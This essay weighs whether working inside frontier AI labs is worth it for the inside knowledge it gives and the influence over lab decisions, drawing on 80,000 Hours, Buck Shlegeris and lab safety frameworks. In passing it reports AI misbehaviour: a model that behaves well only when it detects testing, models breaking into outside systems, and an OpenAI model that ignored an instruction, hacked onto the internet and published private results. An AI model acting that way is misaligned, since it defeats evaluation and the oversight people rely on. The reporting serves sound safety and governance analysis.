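# The knowledge argument and the influence argument for working at frontier AI labs

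## Two reasons for working inside a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Most people there build models, sell them or keep the business running. A minority are safety staff, who work to find, measure or reduce the risks of the lab's models. Some safety staff took the job because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while other people who share that worry think they should not have taken it.

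Safety work at these labs is varied. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists jobs including technical research on alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it), governance research, and the design of company rules for releasing models. Information security is also safety work, since a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Senior posts include OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), OpenAI wanted someone to lead the technical side of the framework it uses to track severe risks.

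Someone worried about AI who takes one of these jobs will work for a company that is building the thing she is worried about. 80,000 Hours' main argument against joining is that most roles at a frontier lab help the company move faster, whether through research or by bringing in customers and investors, and so leave everyone less time to make the systems safe. Safety roles do this less, but they can still do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, has helped developers control models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. The employee may also come to take the risks less seriously because her colleagues do, without having heard a good argument for it, and the pay may keep her in the job after she has concluded that she should leave.

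A researcher inside a lab has stronger models, more computing power, more information and often better collaborators than she would elsewhere. A careful lab can also set an example. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, published in 2023, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar structures the year after. People sometimes add that somebody else will take the job anyway, so a little harm done in it makes no difference. The 80,000 Hours review gives this argument little weight because a job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", and it suggests government institutes, academic groups and independent evaluators as places where the same person could work with less risk of doing damage.

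### The two arguments

Among the reasons for joining, two concern what a person can get or do by being inside.

The **knowledge argument** for working inside a frontier lab is that insiders learn safety-relevant things that outsiders learn later or never. The **influence argument** is that insiders can change the lab's decisions for the better.

Suppose Ana and Ben work at the same lab. Ana tests a new model and discovers that it behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested, which nobody outside the lab will learn for another year. She reports this, but the chief executive keeps to the launch date he had already set, as he would have done if she had never joined. The influence argument therefore fails for Ana, but the knowledge argument holds, because two years later she moves to a government institute and uses what she saw to design better tests. Ben knows nothing about the lab's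 models that a careful reader of its publications doesn't know, so the knowledge argument fails for him. But the influence argument holds, because the chief executive trusts Ben and gives him another month for work on safeguards when he asks for it, though he would have ignored a stranger's letter making the same points.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, treats knowledge as a much stronger reason than influence for taking a lab job. It says one of the job's main attractions is being close to the systems and to the people and pressures that shape them, which makes the risks easier to understand. It says wanting to change a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It adds in a footnote that criticism carries far more weight when it comes from a high performer,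 so even an employee who hopes to persuade should spend nearly all her time doing her own job well.

### From internal test to release decision

How much an insider learns, and how much she can change, depends a good deal on how the lab decides to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) describes that company's procedure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and it is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI defines two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of such harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

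For a model that falls under the framework, the steps are these:

1. **Staff test the model.** They run automated evaluations and compile the results, with any observations that affect how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. They supply evidence; the release decision is not theirs.
2. **An internal group judges the results.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper investigation, for instance by experts who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.
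3. **The group advises on safeguards.** A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how the harm could come about, which protections stand in the way, how well they work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
4. **The chief executive decides.** He, or a person he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk is left.
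5. **The board may step in.** Its Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster, and in doubtful cases it decides whether the framework applies to a model at all. But it only makes recommendations about release. OpenAI says explicitly that its leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership, which receives the group's advice, also appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints the chair, who settles the group's position when necessary.

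Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The chief executive has formal authority over release, but an adviser whom he regularly follows may have real authority. The written rules allow him to reject the group's advice every month or never, so the rules alone don't determine how much influence the group has.

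An ordinary tester has even less influence over the decision. Her finding has to get into the report, hold up in the group's discussion and then convince the chief executive, and it can lose its force at any of these stages even if everyone acts in good faith. On paper, very few people at OpenAI have a say in the decision, but many can learn what the tests found. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material, and may report a suspected breach of the framework.

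Release is also no longer the only decision that matters. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company had judged Critical, in cybersecurity. By then the company was already preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. By November the company had divided a model's life into three stages, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model starts in isolated research environments, then goes to OpenAI's own employees for practical work, and only then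 to the public, with a safety review before each move. Safety staff therefore have more chances to influence decisions, but can also be overruled more often. The advisory group's role in these reviews is less definite than in the 2025 text, which has the group review every deployment that the framework covers. The November account says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, under the oversight of the board committee.

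Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, as a voluntary framework. Under it, the company publishes Risk Reports, with some redactions. A Risk Report covers the company's models together, whereas OpenAI's two reports concern a particular deployment. Each Risk Report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections exist, and gives Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff start using them, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a section on this process.

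It is harder to establish who gives final approval. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* says that comments from the internal risk review go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together give final approval. The approved report and the comments then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a second-hand account from a minor outlet, and it describes version 3.0, which Anthropic has revised four times since February 2026, so these roles may have changed. If the account is right, the process resembles OpenAI's, in which reviewers comment, executives approve, and the bodies above them see the result.

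The Trust has no counterpart in OpenAI's framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, it is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board and advises the leadership on major decisions about AI risk. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, that it approves the choice of reviewers, and that the company must brief it regularly. These powers give the Trust information and, through the board, leverage over the executives, but none lets it veto a particular release.

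Anthropic and OpenAI have both left themselves room to respond to competitors. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone, because the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others went on. It remains free to pause if it sees fit. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. There are respectable reasons for such clauses, but they leave an employee who wants her company to hold back with fewer unconditional rules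 to cite, so she must more often persuade the executives on the merits.

### Override and sidelining

Safety staff can fail to get their way in two ways. In an **override**, the lab hears their advice and decides against it. In **sidelining**, the lab removes them from the decision, from the information used to make it, or from the company.

An overruled employee keeps what she knows and goes on learning, but a sidelined one may stop learning. The chief executive overruled Ana by launching the model despite her report. She had no influence on that decision, but she still has her results, she can watch how the safeguards perform once the public has the model, and she will test the next one in a few months. Now suppose the lab gives the testing of new models to a product team and closes Ana's access to them. She hasn't been overruled, because nobody has asked for her advice. She remembers what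 she found in the old model, but with each new model she can infer less from that about what the lab has, and after a while a well-connected outsider may know as much as she does.

How much she loses depends on what the lab has shut her out of. If she no longer attends the release meeting but still runs the tests, she has lost influence but still has her source of knowledge. If she attends the meeting but doesn't see the test results, she can speak but has little to contribute. If she has left the company, she learns nothing more from the inside, though she may be freer to talk about what she already knows, depending on what she has signed. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

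OpenAI's framework allows the leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group by rejecting its recommendation, or to sideline it on a particular decision by deciding without it. An override is usually easier to detect, at least from inside, because OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and a release that went against them should visibly conflict with that record. Sidelining can look like an ordinary reorganisation, and may even be one. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the company replied that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

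Neither word implies that the lab was wrong. Safety staff make mistakes, and an executive who overrules them may have considered something they missed or misjudged. A lab may also move a team for good reasons and unintentionally stop its members from seeing the next model.

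## What the knowledge argument claims and what it needs

Ana learned something at the lab that later helped a government institute design better tests. For a case like hers to be a reason to take the job, four premises have to hold:

1. Insiders have information that outsiders lack.
2. The information bears on a decision that affects safety.
3. The person who holds it can use it, or can pass it to someone who can.
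4. Nobody could get it more cheaply from outside.

Secret information helps safety only if a decision depends on it and the person who has it can use or share it. It is also hardly worth changing jobs for if it will soon be public.

### How far ahead insiders are

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated how useful inside information is. He works outside the labs but talks to their staff all the time. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), which he drafted and Anders edited, he compares a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now with a job at a frontier lab and all the private information that normally comes with it. He estimates that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were about 2.5.

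This is Shlegeris's informal guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. He adds that it is close to the median view of the lab employees he has asked, and that he would like to see a proper survey. The guess also depends on his access to information. He reads what the labs publish, hears the rumours, and occasionally gets what looks like a leak of something important. A person with no friends in the industry would need to see further ahead to match an insider.

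Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is his estimate of what all the secrets together are worth. He would hear some of them within days and others never. The crystal ball would also show him news from every company, whereas an employee gets private information from one, plus any rumours her employer has picked up about its competitors. She has to wait for the rest like everybody else. So she can know a great deal about one lab and still be only slightly better informed overall.

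Shlegeris counts only information, not the stronger models and extra computing power that 80,000 Hours also gives as reasons to work inside a lab. An engineer who writes code twice as fast with an unreleased model benefits from working there, but that benefit isn't part of the knowledge argument. The distinction is harder to draw when employees use the computing power to run experiments. A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of the post pointed out that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading other people's results, so someone who could only read a lab's files, even all of them, would still know less than someone who worked there.

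### What insiders know

Shlegeris divides inside information into three areas. The first is the labs' safety work and attitudes. Employees know much more than he does about how their company trains its current models to behave, what goes wrong, and what the company does about it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks outsiders know very little about how the labs do this, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Those details could matter to anyone trying to work out whether a model might scheme, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misalignment and whether they are likely to decide well under pressure, which isn't really secret but is hard to judge from outside.

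It is less clear how much any of this should change someone's mind. Some employees Shlegeris knows have moderately revised their views on misalignment because of what they learned at work, while others told him the private information made little difference. Another commenter doubted that character training is so secret, since OpenAI writes about the specification for its models' behaviour and Anthropic has written about its models' personas and worked on an open implementation. But a specification describes the behaviour a company wants, not how training produces it, so this answers only part of Shlegeris's point.

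He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and he would have liked to know then how much more intelligent it was than people expected. OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months, though it was much better than its predecessors in some areas. He thinks insiders now rarely know about such advances so far ahead, because companies release models soon after testing them. Insiders can be surprised too. The public response to ChatGPT seems to have astonished the people who built it, and many employees of American labs didn't expect DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, to be as good as it was.

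Algorithms and architecture come last. Shlegeris gives three examples of technical secrets that did matter for safety:

- Anthropic and OpenAI staff knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI staff probably learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains.
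- OpenAI was at first secretive about reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

All three are now largely public. Shlegeris doubts that the labs have many more such secrets, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of capabilities. But *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Open-weight developers also train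 partly on the output of closed models, so they can catch up without discovering how the closed models work, as Shlegeris concedes in a footnote. One commenter had the impression that the labs have kept many trade secrets, and could not reconcile this with the small gap. Even if that commenter is right, algorithms may belong at the bottom of the list. Shlegeris thinks that no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 has been important for understanding alignment, so a safety researcher might learn very little from a lab's algorithmic secrets, even valuable ones.

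### What insiders don't know

Labs don't show everything to everyone who works for them. Shlegeris estimates that technical employees have more than half of the knowledge that separates an outside researcher like him from the company's chief executive. They could still be missing a good deal, and he gives no figure for people in policy or communications.

One piece of evidence suggests that technical staff, at Anthropic at least, can see a fair amount of what the company doesn't publish. Anthropic cut passages from a public risk report because they could help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive, but said it had made the missing text broadly available to its technical employees. This evidence covers only one kind of document, written to be read, and doesn't show that the same employees can follow a discussion among executives about a launch date.

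A company can hold information that nobody there knows. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. According to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest incident, by Anthropic's own account, happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. During those three months, an Anthropic employee knew no more about the incident than an outsider did unless she happened to open the right file.

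Working inside a lab can also make someone less curious. A commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that employees who are sure their lab has the secret of some capability may ignore outside work on it, much as established companies have known about new competitors and thought them irrelevant.

### Whether the advantage will shrink or grow

Shlegeris expects the information advantage to shrink in the near term. Close competition keeps a lab from withholding a finished model for seven months, and once the model is released, outsiders can test it themselves. He expects the advantage to grow again if one lab pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its own research. That lab would be under less pressure to release its models, and it would also have a reason to withhold them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026)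 points out that a model that speeds up AI research would help the lab's competitors as well.

The time models spend inside a lab before release did shorten for a while. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, released in 2025, they could establish only that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access for three weeks before release, so OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Staff also seem to have had early access to some later models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but doesn't state how long staff had them before release.

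In 2026 the labs began to withhold some models entirely. Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to the model's system card. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and released it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. In August Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which employees were using "heavily" and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

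An outsider can't easily tell how far ahead Model 2 was. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. But on a measure of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model's capabilities. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When tests stop registering improvements, outsiders learn less from published scores, and more of what can be known about a model comes from using it every day.

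The trend appears to have continued. In November, Axios reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's summary, *'Stop training new models'*. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that people at both labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These are second-hand accounts of what unnamed people said. If they are roughly right, the shrinkage was brief and ended for a different reason from the one Shlegeris gave. He thought a lab would hold models back once it was safely ahead, but the employees in these accounts thought the models were too dangerous to release.

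Of the people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half of them expected labs to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. One predicted that a lab would train a large model, never release it, and use it to produce cheaper ones for sale.

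Even if labs released models promptly, some of the gap would remain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from internally deployed ones, which it defines as models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can also use them. Customers can find out what a released model is able to do, but not how much the lab lets it do unsupervised on the lab's own systems. Employees can often find that out.

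By contrast, new laws in California and New York require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Delaney and colleagues. The companies have wide discretion over what they report. Shlegeris mentions the California law as a weak form of the transparency he would like, but still expects the leading company to become more opaque. He thinks information will matter most during that period, because when progress is faster, a researcher who is two months behind may find much of her work irrelevant.

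### Whether the information bears on a decision

Economists call the expected gain from learning something before a decision its *value of information*. This value is zero if nobody's decision could change, so not everything a lab hides is worth knowing. The exact mixture of data in a training run, for example, may be worth a lot of money to a competitor but make no difference to any choice about safety.

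The decision may be the lab's choice to release a model, a researcher's choice of project, an official's choice of what to put in a regulation, or an employee's choice to resign. Shlegeris wants inside information mainly for choices like the researcher's, because it would help him see what future models will be like, how companies will train and use them, and which safety measures are promising or already in place. For example, he would like to know more about how the labs train reasoning models, particularly whether the training puts pressure on the chain of thought. If it does, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to whoever grades it, and a researcher whose safety method consists of reading that reasoning should perhaps work on something else.

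Anthropic's August report contained information of this kind. Mowshowitz picks out its disclosures that the company had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Turning the filters on was an easy decision, so any employee who noticed the gap and reported it would have been useful.

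So the second premise is sometimes true, and most often in the area Shlegeris ranks first. But he also says he currently learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions. If he is right, most of what he would learn inside wouldn't change what he does, and 2.5 months of foresight is worth less to him than it sounds.

### Who can act on it

The third premise is that the holder can use the information or pass it to someone who can. This is a claim about power, since information changes nothing until someone with some control over events acts differently because of it. The knowledge argument therefore requires at least some influence.

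The knowledge argument requires the insider's knowledge to influence some decision, though not necessarily one of the lab's. A researcher who finds out how her company trains its models can choose experiments that suit those models, which requires control only over her own working time. Ana used what she knew in her next job. An employee might also publish, talk to a regulator or become a whistleblower. In each of these cases, she may have no counterfactual influence on the lab's decisions and still improve somebody else's. But if her only plan is to tell the chief executive, her knowledge is useful only if he listens, and the knowledge argument then needs the influence argument to be true as well.

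Confidentiality makes the third premise harder to satisfy. The people Shlegeris knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, though he still hears a fair amount that way. The insider's advantage is knowing the rest, which is mostly commercially valuable or otherwise sensitive. An employee is therefore least free to share the information that is hardest to get from outside. She can use it in her own work at the lab, but anyone whose argument relies on her informing the rest of the world has to explain how she will do it.

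Information also becomes outdated. If an insider is typically 2.5 months ahead of outsiders, an employee who leaves and stays silent for a year has little news to share. Outsiders had known about Ana's finding for a year by the time she changed jobs, so her contribution to the institute was the detail of how the model had behaved and how her tests had caught it. Knowledge of how a lab works and whom to trust there probably stays useful longer than knowledge of its latest model.

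### Whether outsiders can get it for less

The easiest alternative to working at a lab is to wait for the information to come out. A ten-week delay matters little to someone planning a five-year research programme, but it may make the information useless to an official who must decide this month whether a model is safe.

Outsiders can also read what the labs publish, and the labs now publish more than they used to. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 runs to about a hundred pages and describes how the company monitors its own use of its coding agent, though one appendix is fully redacted. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but after reading the 186 pages of the August edition he said that he had been wrong and that almost all of the material was new. The August edition appeared a month after the period it covered, a shorter delay than Shlegeris's 2.5 months. The delay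 was much longer for the missing filters, which had been off since May 2025, fifteen months before the public learned of it.

Some outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic has said it will show some external reviewers the redacted passages of a risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR raised no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence in that part of the February report. Embedded evaluators see even more, because they work inside a lab, though they aren't its employees.

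Outsiders also learn things by accident. On 26 March 2026, twelve days before the official announcement, Fortune (2026) revealed that Mythos existed. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software had left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. They included a draft announcement that described the model's cyber capabilities and said it was very expensive to run. Anyone could then learn what Anthropic's employees had known for a month, but people planning a career in policy can't rely on such leaks.

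Outsiders often get information that is thin or late. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Readers could tell that something was wrong, but not which models he meant or how badly they had behaved. A month earlier OpenAI had said that it paused internal use of a new model because of incidents during long tasks. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them there. That account was detailed, but outsiders read it only after the company had dealt with the model.

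The fourth premise also depends on the downsides of taking the job. If a researcher would join a lab anyway because she can do her best work there, the information is an extra benefit and doesn't need to be worth much. If her role would mainly help the company build more capable models faster, the information has to be valuable enough to outweigh the harm she does, and learning one company's secrets ten weeks early probably isn't.

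## What the influence argument claims and what it needs

Ben got another month for work on safeguards because the chief executive trusted him. Someone who takes a lab job in the hope of doing the same relies on four premises:

1. The position gives her some say over the lab's decisions.
2. The lab decides differently from how it would have decided without her.
3. The difference makes things safer.
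4. The help she gives to the lab's other work doesn't cancel the gain.

Having a say is the easiest of these to notice, but it is the weakest evidence for the argument. If Ben attends every release meeting and argues for a delay that the chief executive had already chosen, he has a say but no counterfactual influence. Or he might win the extra month, only for the lab to spend it on safeguards that don't work. Even if the safeguards work well, the code Ben writes during the rest of the year might bring the next, more dangerous model forward by two months.

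### Four kinds of influence

The most direct way to influence a decision is to hold formal authority over it. Anca Dragan used to be head of safety at Google DeepMind and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, the company's main model. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves, and whoever runs it can settle some questions without persuading anyone above them. Formal authority doesn't depend on knowing more than other people, since a badly informed executive still makes the decision, though probably a worse one. But few people hold such posts, and newcomers almost never do.

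More people can give advice. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that his team has no veto and that its role is "advisory". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule its recommendations. When Shah thinks something is wrong, he goes to Dragan, and if she agrees, she takes it one step higher and recommends against the launch. Shah doesn't think a safety team should want a veto, because that would treat the company as an enemy. He sees his job as giving the people in charge the information they need to decide well.

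Of the four kinds of influence, advice depends most on knowing more than the decision-maker. If Pichai already knew everything Shah knew about a model, he would have little reason to ask Shah for advice. It may be enough that the adviser has spent a month on a question to which the executive can give ten minutes, even if she knows nothing secret. But the executive may discount her advice if he suspects that she wants something different, a problem economists have modelled.

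Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends becoming this sort of adviser. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people often overlook how much they could achieve as a neutral technical expert whom decision-makers trust. The expert has to say when a fear is exaggerated, or nobody will listen when she is worried. She must also work out who makes decisions and spend a lot of time on things other than research. Nanda thinks Shah has made DeepMind safer largely in this way.

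An employee can also do safety work that needs nobody's permission. According to Nanda, DeepMind's safety team has a good deal of freedom to choose its projects. If it expects a problem to become serious in six or twelve months, it can start on a solution now. The team will need agreement later to put the result into a product, but when the problem arrives, the executives will have an option they wouldn't otherwise have had. This work takes skill, time and access to the models, but it doesn't require the team to know more than the chief executive, as long as he doesn't interfere.

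Finally, employees can act together. If thirty engineers say they will resign unless the chief executive postpones a launch, he may postpone it because they would be hard to replace, even though they have told him nothing new. Usually, though, acting together is less confrontational. Nanda looks for colleagues who want the same change as the safety team for a different reason. A product team may want to stop a model cheating on its tasks because customers dislike it, while the safety team wants to catch deception, and the two teams can push for the same tool.

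Junior staff have most of their influence through colleagues too. Nanda says the vast majority of people who affect safety at DeepMind don't advise executives. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and everyone else gives them a stronger case by showing that a method works, reducing its cost or writing the code. A busy manager is more likely to accept finished code than to assign engineers to a promising idea.

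### Ten people at a careless lab

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris considers people who have no authority and whose advice nobody wants. He imagines a careless, rushed AI developer that sometimes talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. Ten of its employees are really concerned about misalignment, but they have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power.

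The ten have some freedom, because Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many startups, mostly lets people get on with whatever they are willing to do. They can introduce safety measures that are cheap and don't get in anyone's way, but the company will drop any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. Their jobs are secure only while the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them.

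Within those limits, they can try to do the same things as safety staff at a responsible company. They can reduce the chance that a model escapes or does serious damage, study how to build models that people could safely trust, and collect evidence of danger in the hope that leadership will start to care. Shlegeris thinks that ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, and he would like every major developer to have at least a few such people.

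Shlegeris says that ten is "much better than zero". At a company that ignores misalignment, nobody else would do even the easy things that take few resources, so nearly everything the ten achieve would not happen without them. They could also use research that outsiders design for them, since he expects far more people outside the company than inside it to worry about catastrophe. He thinks one more safety-minded employee makes much less difference at Anthropic, because many people there will already try to put reasonable measures in place. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills.

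Several people replied that he was too optimistic. One commenter wrote that he "far overestimates" what such a group could do and what resources it would get. Another pointed out that 3% of a frontier lab's computing power is worth a vast amount of money, and that a careless company would have to divert that computing power from work it cares about to work it doesn't.

Shah made the most detailed objection. Ten people out of a thousand researchers would have 1% of the computing power if it were shared equally, but he guessed that they would get about 0.3%, because the company would find their work less useful than other people's. He didn't think this mattered much, since a team can do useful safety work on 0.3%. He was much more doubtful that the ten could avoid getting in anyone's way. A lab's systems are complicated, and almost any useful change makes somebody's work harder, if only because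 the safety team has to keep asking people for information. He thought ten AGI safety researchers chosen at random probably wouldn't accomplish much.

Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considers unusual but not unknown among AI safety people. He added that the ten would mostly work on how the company uses models internally, where there is less to disrupt than in a public product. He also said that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah conceded that he might be, but he would still bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him than disagree.

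Much of this disagreement is about who the ten people are. Shlegeris describes a thoughtful group that includes a few skilled operators, and Shah allows that a really well-selected group might do something. Neither gives an example of such a group and what it achieved, so both are relying on their impressions as experienced people.

The company could also take away the freedom the plan depends on. Another commenter suggested that it might stop teams from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers, or use AI to run its most important project with only a few trusted people. Any of these would sideline the ten without anyone having to reject their advice.

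### What the lab would have done anyway

Nanda thinks there are many safety improvements that nobody at a lab opposes but that won't happen for a long time, if ever, unless the safety team makes them happen. He once assumed that a safety team could change very little, just as an ordinary investor in the stock market should expect that somebody else has already taken any easy profit. He reasoned that someone was probably already working on any safety measure that would make the company money, and that nobody would allow one that wouldn't. He now thinks this is badly wrong because companies are "not efficient markets internally". Hedge funds employ people to look for missed opportunities all day, but a lab has hardly anyone whose job is to look across the whole company for missed ways of making it safer.

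His interviewer objected that a company would presumably develop any safety method that made its product better, whoever worked there. Nanda replied that it would do so late and in a hurry. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. That often works, but Nanda doesn't expect it to work for deception, and by the time the company needs something better, nobody will have time to invent it. On this account, the difference a safety researcher makes is often that a better solution is ready sooner. That matters, but less than the difference between having safeguards and having none.

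Shah's description of DeepMind suggests a further limit. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, languages and following instructions, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly damage another. The company can therefore make only a few of the many helpful safety improvements at a time. Shah thinks its leaders do care about safety, but he advises outsiders to treat the company as if it were apathetic and to show exactly what it should do and why this won't make anything else worse.

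If a lab has room for three improvements this quarter, an adviser with a fourth good idea can get it adopted only by displacing someone else's. Her counterfactual influence is then the difference in value between the two ideas, which may be slight even if the executives do exactly what she says. An engineer who can get changes through more quickly may add more by making room for a fourth improvement. This fits what Shah says about hiring. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, summarises the difficulty on Shah's team as carrying out obvious improvements inside a complicated organisation, rather than thinking of them.

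Shah also believes that company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI systems safe at a technical level. He leads such a team, so he is well placed to know but also has an interest in believing it. Even if he is right, the next person to join a safety team may not make much difference.

Many who join hope for a different sort of influence. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has spoken to people with machine learning backgrounds who took lab jobs to affect management's big decisions. Wiblin told Nanda that Barnes thinks this takes a specialised skill, talking to everybody and building a consensus, which researchers often lack and have little time to practise. Nanda saw some truth in this. He thinks that joining a lab merely because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that having a plan is much better.

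### Steering a lab against its interests

Joe Rogero, who tells every software engineer who asks him not to work at a frontier lab, says he has a hard time even stating a strong case for influence. He thinks nobody who enters the field now will be in a position to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. To steer a lab, he argues, a newcomer would have to:

- win a position of influence in an organisation that is already committed to going faster;
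- avoid coming to think as the organisation does;
- push all of it against its economic incentives;
- withstand the backlash for long enough to make a difference.

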